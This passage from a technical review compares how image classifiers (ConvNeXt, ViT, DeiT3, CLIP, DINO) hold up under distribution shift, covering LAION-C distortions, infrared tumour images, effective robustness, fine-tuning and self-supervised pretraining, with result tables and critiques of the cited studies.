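The networks' ranking also depended on the type of shift. With the cartoon style, the ranking was the same at every strength. With the painting style, ViT-B did best at low strength and worst at high strength. ConvNeXt-B's failures on paintings jumped at a strength of about 1.5, while DeiT3-B's rose steadily.

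A classifier built from an image generator did worse than the standard designs. On a smaller set of snow and cartoon images, its accuracy fell by 10.6 points on average, compared with 7 for a supervised transformer.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

Li and colleagues used LAION-C's six artificial distortions to compare two convolutional networks and two transformers. All four had learned to match LAION's web images with captions before training further on ImageNet. The table shows their accuracy in per cent.

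| Test images | ConvNeXt-XXL | ViT-H | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undistorted | 88.6 | 88.6 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
| Mosaic of other photographs | 53.0 | 45.2 | 37.6 | 36.8 |
| Bent vertical lines | 53.4 | 51.2 | 43.8 | 35.2 |
| Strips shifted sideways | 71.8 | 69.8 | 44.4 | 35.8 |
| Light and dark checkerboard | 77.4 | 88.2 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Scattered geometric shapes | 52.2 | 64.4 | 50.4 | 37.6 |
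| Patches from other images | 20.8 | 24.6 | 23.2 | 19.2 |
| LAION-C average | 54.8 | 57.3 | 42.3 | 36.4 |

The two large networks are equally accurate on ImageNet and differ by only 2.5 points on LAION-C overall, but they fail on different distortions. The convolutional network is 7.8 points ahead on mosaics, and the transformer is 10.8 points ahead on checkerboards. Li and colleagues suggest that a transformer's attention and separate patches help it process light and dark squares independently.

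The smaller pair doesn't support this explanation. ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B score the same on checkerboards, and the convolutional network is ahead on every other distortion. The small transformer may be at a disadvantage because its patches are 32 pixels wide, while the large one's are 14. The large pair isn't perfectly matched either, since ViT-H had an extra round of training on a larger version of ImageNet. These results are good evidence that two networks with the same ImageNet accuracy can fail on different shifts, but they don't establish that either design has a particular weakness.

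The results for shapes and patches are less reliable than the rest. For ViT-H, Li and colleagues report 64.4% on shapes and 24.6% on patches in their main results, but their results broken down by distortion strength average about 12% on shapes and 45% on patches. For the other four distortions, the two sets of results agree.

This also weakens the suggestion that training networks to fill in masked parts of images teaches them to cope with hidden objects. BEiT-v2, a transformer trained this way, scored 43.8% on patches, much better than ViT-H, but only 11.8% on shapes, which also hide objects. Its scores resemble those in the conflicting breakdown, so the contrast may come from an error in the data.

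### Infrared images of tissue

Changing the architecture may help little when the problem is what the training images make easy to learn. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find prostate tumours in infrared images, which record chemical information in ten channels. They also stained and photographed the same tissue. On new patients, a ResNet-50 was right on 83.9% of the stained images but only 76.4% of the infrared ones.

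| Change to the infrared model | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50) | 76.4% | – |
| ConvNeXt, convolutional | 78.9% | 2.5 points |
| Swin v2, transformer | 77.3% | 0.9 points |
| MLP-mixer, neither convolution nor attention | 78.3% | 1.9 points |
| Infrared images converted to imitation stained images | 83.2% | 6.8 points |

The 95% margins of error for the three alternative networks are at least 6 points either way, so their small gains could be chance. Converting the images adds no new information about the tissue, yet it helped far more than switching to any of these networks.

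Oh and colleagues attribute the problem to simplicity bias, a network's tendency to learn easy patterns first. The infrared spectrum alone classifies most training images correctly, so a network gains little by learning the shapes of cells and glands. When they replaced each infrared image with its average spectrum, accuracy fell by less than half a point. They split the training and test images by patient, so the experiment doesn't measure how the architectures would do at a new hospital. But a network that has learned only the easiest cue has no other cue to use if that one changes.

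### A test of 204 ImageNet models

In 2020, before CLIP and similar models were common, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Many of the models came from robustness research, including some with modified architectures, some trained on heavily altered images, and some trained adversarially, on images with tiny changes designed to cause errors.

They measured effective robustness, meaning accuracy above what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts, and added a second measure:

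relative robustness = shifted accuracy with the method − shifted accuracy of the same model without it

A useful method should raise both. On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, most methods raised neither by much, and different architectures did about as well as their ImageNet accuracy predicted. Success on computed corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24), and robustness to adversarial changes had almost no correlation with it (−0.05).

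Adversarial training did make predictions steadier on two sets of video frames. The test compares a model's accuracy on one frame with its accuracy on the worst of the frames around it, which look nearly the same to a person. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set and 4.9 on the other. This makes sense because they had learned to ignore small changes. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s had an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points, which means that on average they got fewer of the worst frames right than an ordinary ResNet-50.

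One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 on the drawings and sculptures in ImageNet-R. Adversarial training helped here, so whether it is worth using depends on the shift.

The pattern was different on ImageNet-A. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored near chance on ImageNet-A, but above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. The jump occurs because the photographs were selected using ResNet-50's errors.

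Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, though it did not always help. On the sets built from new photographs or video frames, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points. One network trained with JFT, Google's private collection of 300 million images, gained 1.1 points, while another trained on the same collection lost 0.2.

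Taori and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size by training networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. More images of the same kind evidently don't improve effective robustness to that shift, at least up to ImageNet's size. Variety is therefore a plausible explanation for the gains from larger collections, though those networks also differed in how they were trained.

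### Larger networks

Larger networks usually do better under shift, but not every increase in size helps. On CNS-Bench, the relative corruption error of the five DeiT3 transformers, from smallest to largest, was 0.747, 0.758, 0.610, 0.574 and 0.582. On LAION-C, ConvNeXt-XXL beat ConvNeXt-B by 12.5 points, but by only one point on ImageNet. The two were also trained differently after web pretraining, so size may not explain the whole gain.

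Dünkel and colleagues argue that larger networks do better under shift only because they are more accurate to begin with. Controlling for in-distribution accuracy in the DeiT3 family, they found that networks with more parameters did slightly worse under shift (a partial correlation of −0.358), but five networks are very few for such a calculation. The smallest and largest DeiT3 were both 92% accurate on the benchmark's own unshifted images, yet they scored 77% and 81% under the strongest shift. Higher initial accuracy therefore can't explain the larger network's advantage on those images.

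A theoretical case for size comes from Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They assume that a shift moves each input from x to x + δ, while the rule g that links input to answer stays the same:

y = g(x + δ) + ε

Here ε is random noise, and the movement δ doesn't depend on x. Their model computes many random features from the input and fits the training answers exactly, including the noise. On unshifted data this adds little error, because the model stores the noise in many weak features that hardly overlap between examples. Under the shift, those features cause more error, and more training examples don't remove it. Adding more features reduces it, because the overlap between examples shrinks further. Averaging several separately trained models has a similar effect.

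Hao and colleagues also cite earlier theoretical work that reached the opposite conclusion, that larger models can more easily rely on unstable features, such as a hospital's stain, and fail when those features change.

Both arguments can be right because they concern different shifts. The proof that favours larger networks assumes that the shift doesn't depend on what the image shows. A shortcut that reverses at a new hospital breaks this assumption, because images of tumours and of healthy tissue then change in opposite directions. Even then, a larger network won't necessarily do worse. *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (Shi, Torr and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which transformers handled shortcuts better than convolutional networks when the models were larger and had more training data.

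### Why CLIP loses less

CLIP can classify a photograph without training on ImageNet's labels by comparing it with written class names, which is called zero-shot use. On CNS-Bench, a base-sized CLIP transformer without ImageNet fine-tuning had a relative corruption error of 0.230, far below VMamba's 0.574. CLIP's accuracy fell only from 87% on unshifted images to 81% under the strongest shift.

DeiT3-B still made slightly fewer errors overall, and CLIP was ahead only at the two strongest levels, by about two points each. The benchmark may also favour CLIP, because CLIP was used to help select which generated images to keep.

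CLIP differs from ordinary ImageNet networks in its training images, use of captions, training objective and zero-shot use. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues tested whether captions were necessary for its effective robustness in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021). They took a convolutional network trained to classify JFT's images and, without training it further, used it to classify ImageNet images by matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's. Its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower than CLIP's, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was about the same.

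The gain evidently doesn't require captions. Diverse training data is a plausible explanation, because Andreassen and colleagues found that networks pretrained on larger and more diverse collections had higher effective robustness. Size and diversity increased together in those collections, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Pretraining data also can't be the whole explanation. When researchers kept CLIP's features but trained a new last layer on ImageNet, the effective robustness disappeared, even though the pretraining data was the same.

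Another possibility is that CLIP, like other web-trained models, has seen the kinds of image in the test. Dünkel and colleagues raise a similar point about a transformer pretrained on the full ImageNet collection of about 21,800 classes. It had a relative corruption error of 0.722, compared with 0.926 for the same design trained on the usual 1,000 classes.

Some results on LAION-C fit this objection. The ViT-B pretrained on LAION scored 36.4%, while a ViT-B pretrained on the full ImageNet collection scored 47.1%, although the two were almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs (85.4% and 85.5%). Pretraining on web images therefore brought no visible advantage on unfamiliar distortions. However, the ImageNet-pretrained model used smaller patches, which may have helped. A larger CLIP model reached 57.8%, so web pretraining doesn't prevent a network from handling distortions that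 were rare or absent in its training data.

### How fine-tuning changes the gain

Andreassen and colleagues tested pretrained networks after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Effective robustness rose until partway through fine-tuning, then declined. For a large network pretrained on JFT, it had vanished on ImageNetV2 by the end, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from random weights never gained noticeable effective robustness.

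Andreassen and colleagues found that accuracy rose during fine-tuning on both the original and shifted test sets, while effective robustness fell. Suppose a network partway through fine-tuning scores 70% on ImageNet and 61% on a shifted set, where its ImageNet accuracy predicts 58%. Its effective robustness is 3 points. By the end it scores 85% and 75%, exactly as predicted, so its effective robustness is zero even though its accuracy on the shifted set has risen 14 points.

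Pretrained networks may still lose something useful as their accuracy rises. At their peak effective robustness, they correctly classified about 10% of the images that every other model got wrong. None of the several methods tested kept effective robustness high at high accuracy. Changing the learning rate or training only the last layer didn't prevent the decline either.

The CNS-Bench scores show the same trade-off for CLIP. ImageNet fine-tuning raised the base-sized transformer's relative corruption error from 0.230 to 0.482 but cut its total errors by a third.

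Fine-tuning can also reduce the loss under shift. DINO is a transformer trained on ImageNet images without labels. When developers trained only its last layer to classify images, its relative corruption error was 0.851. When they fine-tuned the whole network, it was 0.636 or 0.676 (the benchmark's results give both figures).

### Learning with and without labels

DINO uses self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabeled images, for instance by producing similar features for two altered copies of the same photograph. Many pathology foundation models are pretrained this way.

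Dünkel and colleagues report that self-supervised pretraining makes networks more robust than training with labels. In their comparison, three self-supervised transformers had relative corruption errors between 0.636 and 0.732, while a supervised one, ViT-B, had 0.926. But ViT-B was trained with an older recipe. DeiT3-B, which was also trained on ImageNet's labels, had an error of 0.610, lower than all three self-supervised networks. Much of the apparent benefit of self-supervision may come from the weak baseline.

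Shi and colleagues made a closer comparison by training the same convolutional network, DenseNet-121, in different ways. They tried three self-supervised methods as well as autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. They froze each network's features and trained a new last layer on 10% of the images from the new source. The table gives accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over the methods of each kind.

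| How the features were learned | Camelyon17, new hospital | Satellite images, worst region in later years |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 89.8% | 29.6% |
| Autoencoder | 86.9% | 22.8% |
| Supervised | 86.8% | 35.6% |

Self-supervised features were 3 points better than supervised ones on tissue images and 6 points worse on satellite images. The lead on tissue depends on the method. SimCLR reached 92.7%, but SimSiam scored 86.7%, no better than supervised training.

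These scores don't apply to a hospital with no labels, because they depend on labels for 10% of the test hospital's data, which is about 8,500 patches on Camelyon17. When the last layer was trained only on the original hospitals, self-supervised features averaged 81.0%, supervised features 79.4% and autoencoders 55.2%. The order on satellite images also stayed the same without new labels.

Shi and colleagues emphasize that unsupervised features lose less accuracy under shift. On satellite images, accuracy fell by 9.1 points with self-supervised features and 37.7 with supervised ones. But these figures imply that the supervised network started at about 73% and the self-supervised ones at 39%. Much of the smaller drop comes from having less accuracy to lose, and the supervised network was still more accurate after the shift.

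The ranking changed when they added a shortcut by selecting training images so that the region, or the hospital, fully predicted the label. On satellite images, self-supervised features then scored 26.9% and supervised features 25.7%. On tissue images, the lead of self-supervised features grew from 3 points to 7.5.

An artificial test by Shi and colleagues helps explain why. They joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a plane, so that in training either half was enough to predict the label. They then trained a new last layer on images where the two halves no longer matched. This layer identified the photograph 86.1% of the time using self-supervised features, but only 51.5% of the time using supervised features, barely better than guessing. The supervised network had learned the digit, which was easier and enough to predict the label, so its training didn't push it to learn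 the photograph too. Self-supervised training didn't use the labels, and its features kept information about both halves.

Self-supervised features are therefore most promising when the training labels contain a strong shortcut and a developer can get some labelled images without it. Even then, the benefit can be small. On the satellite images with the added shortcut, self-supervised features led by only 1.2 points, about as large as the variation between training runs.
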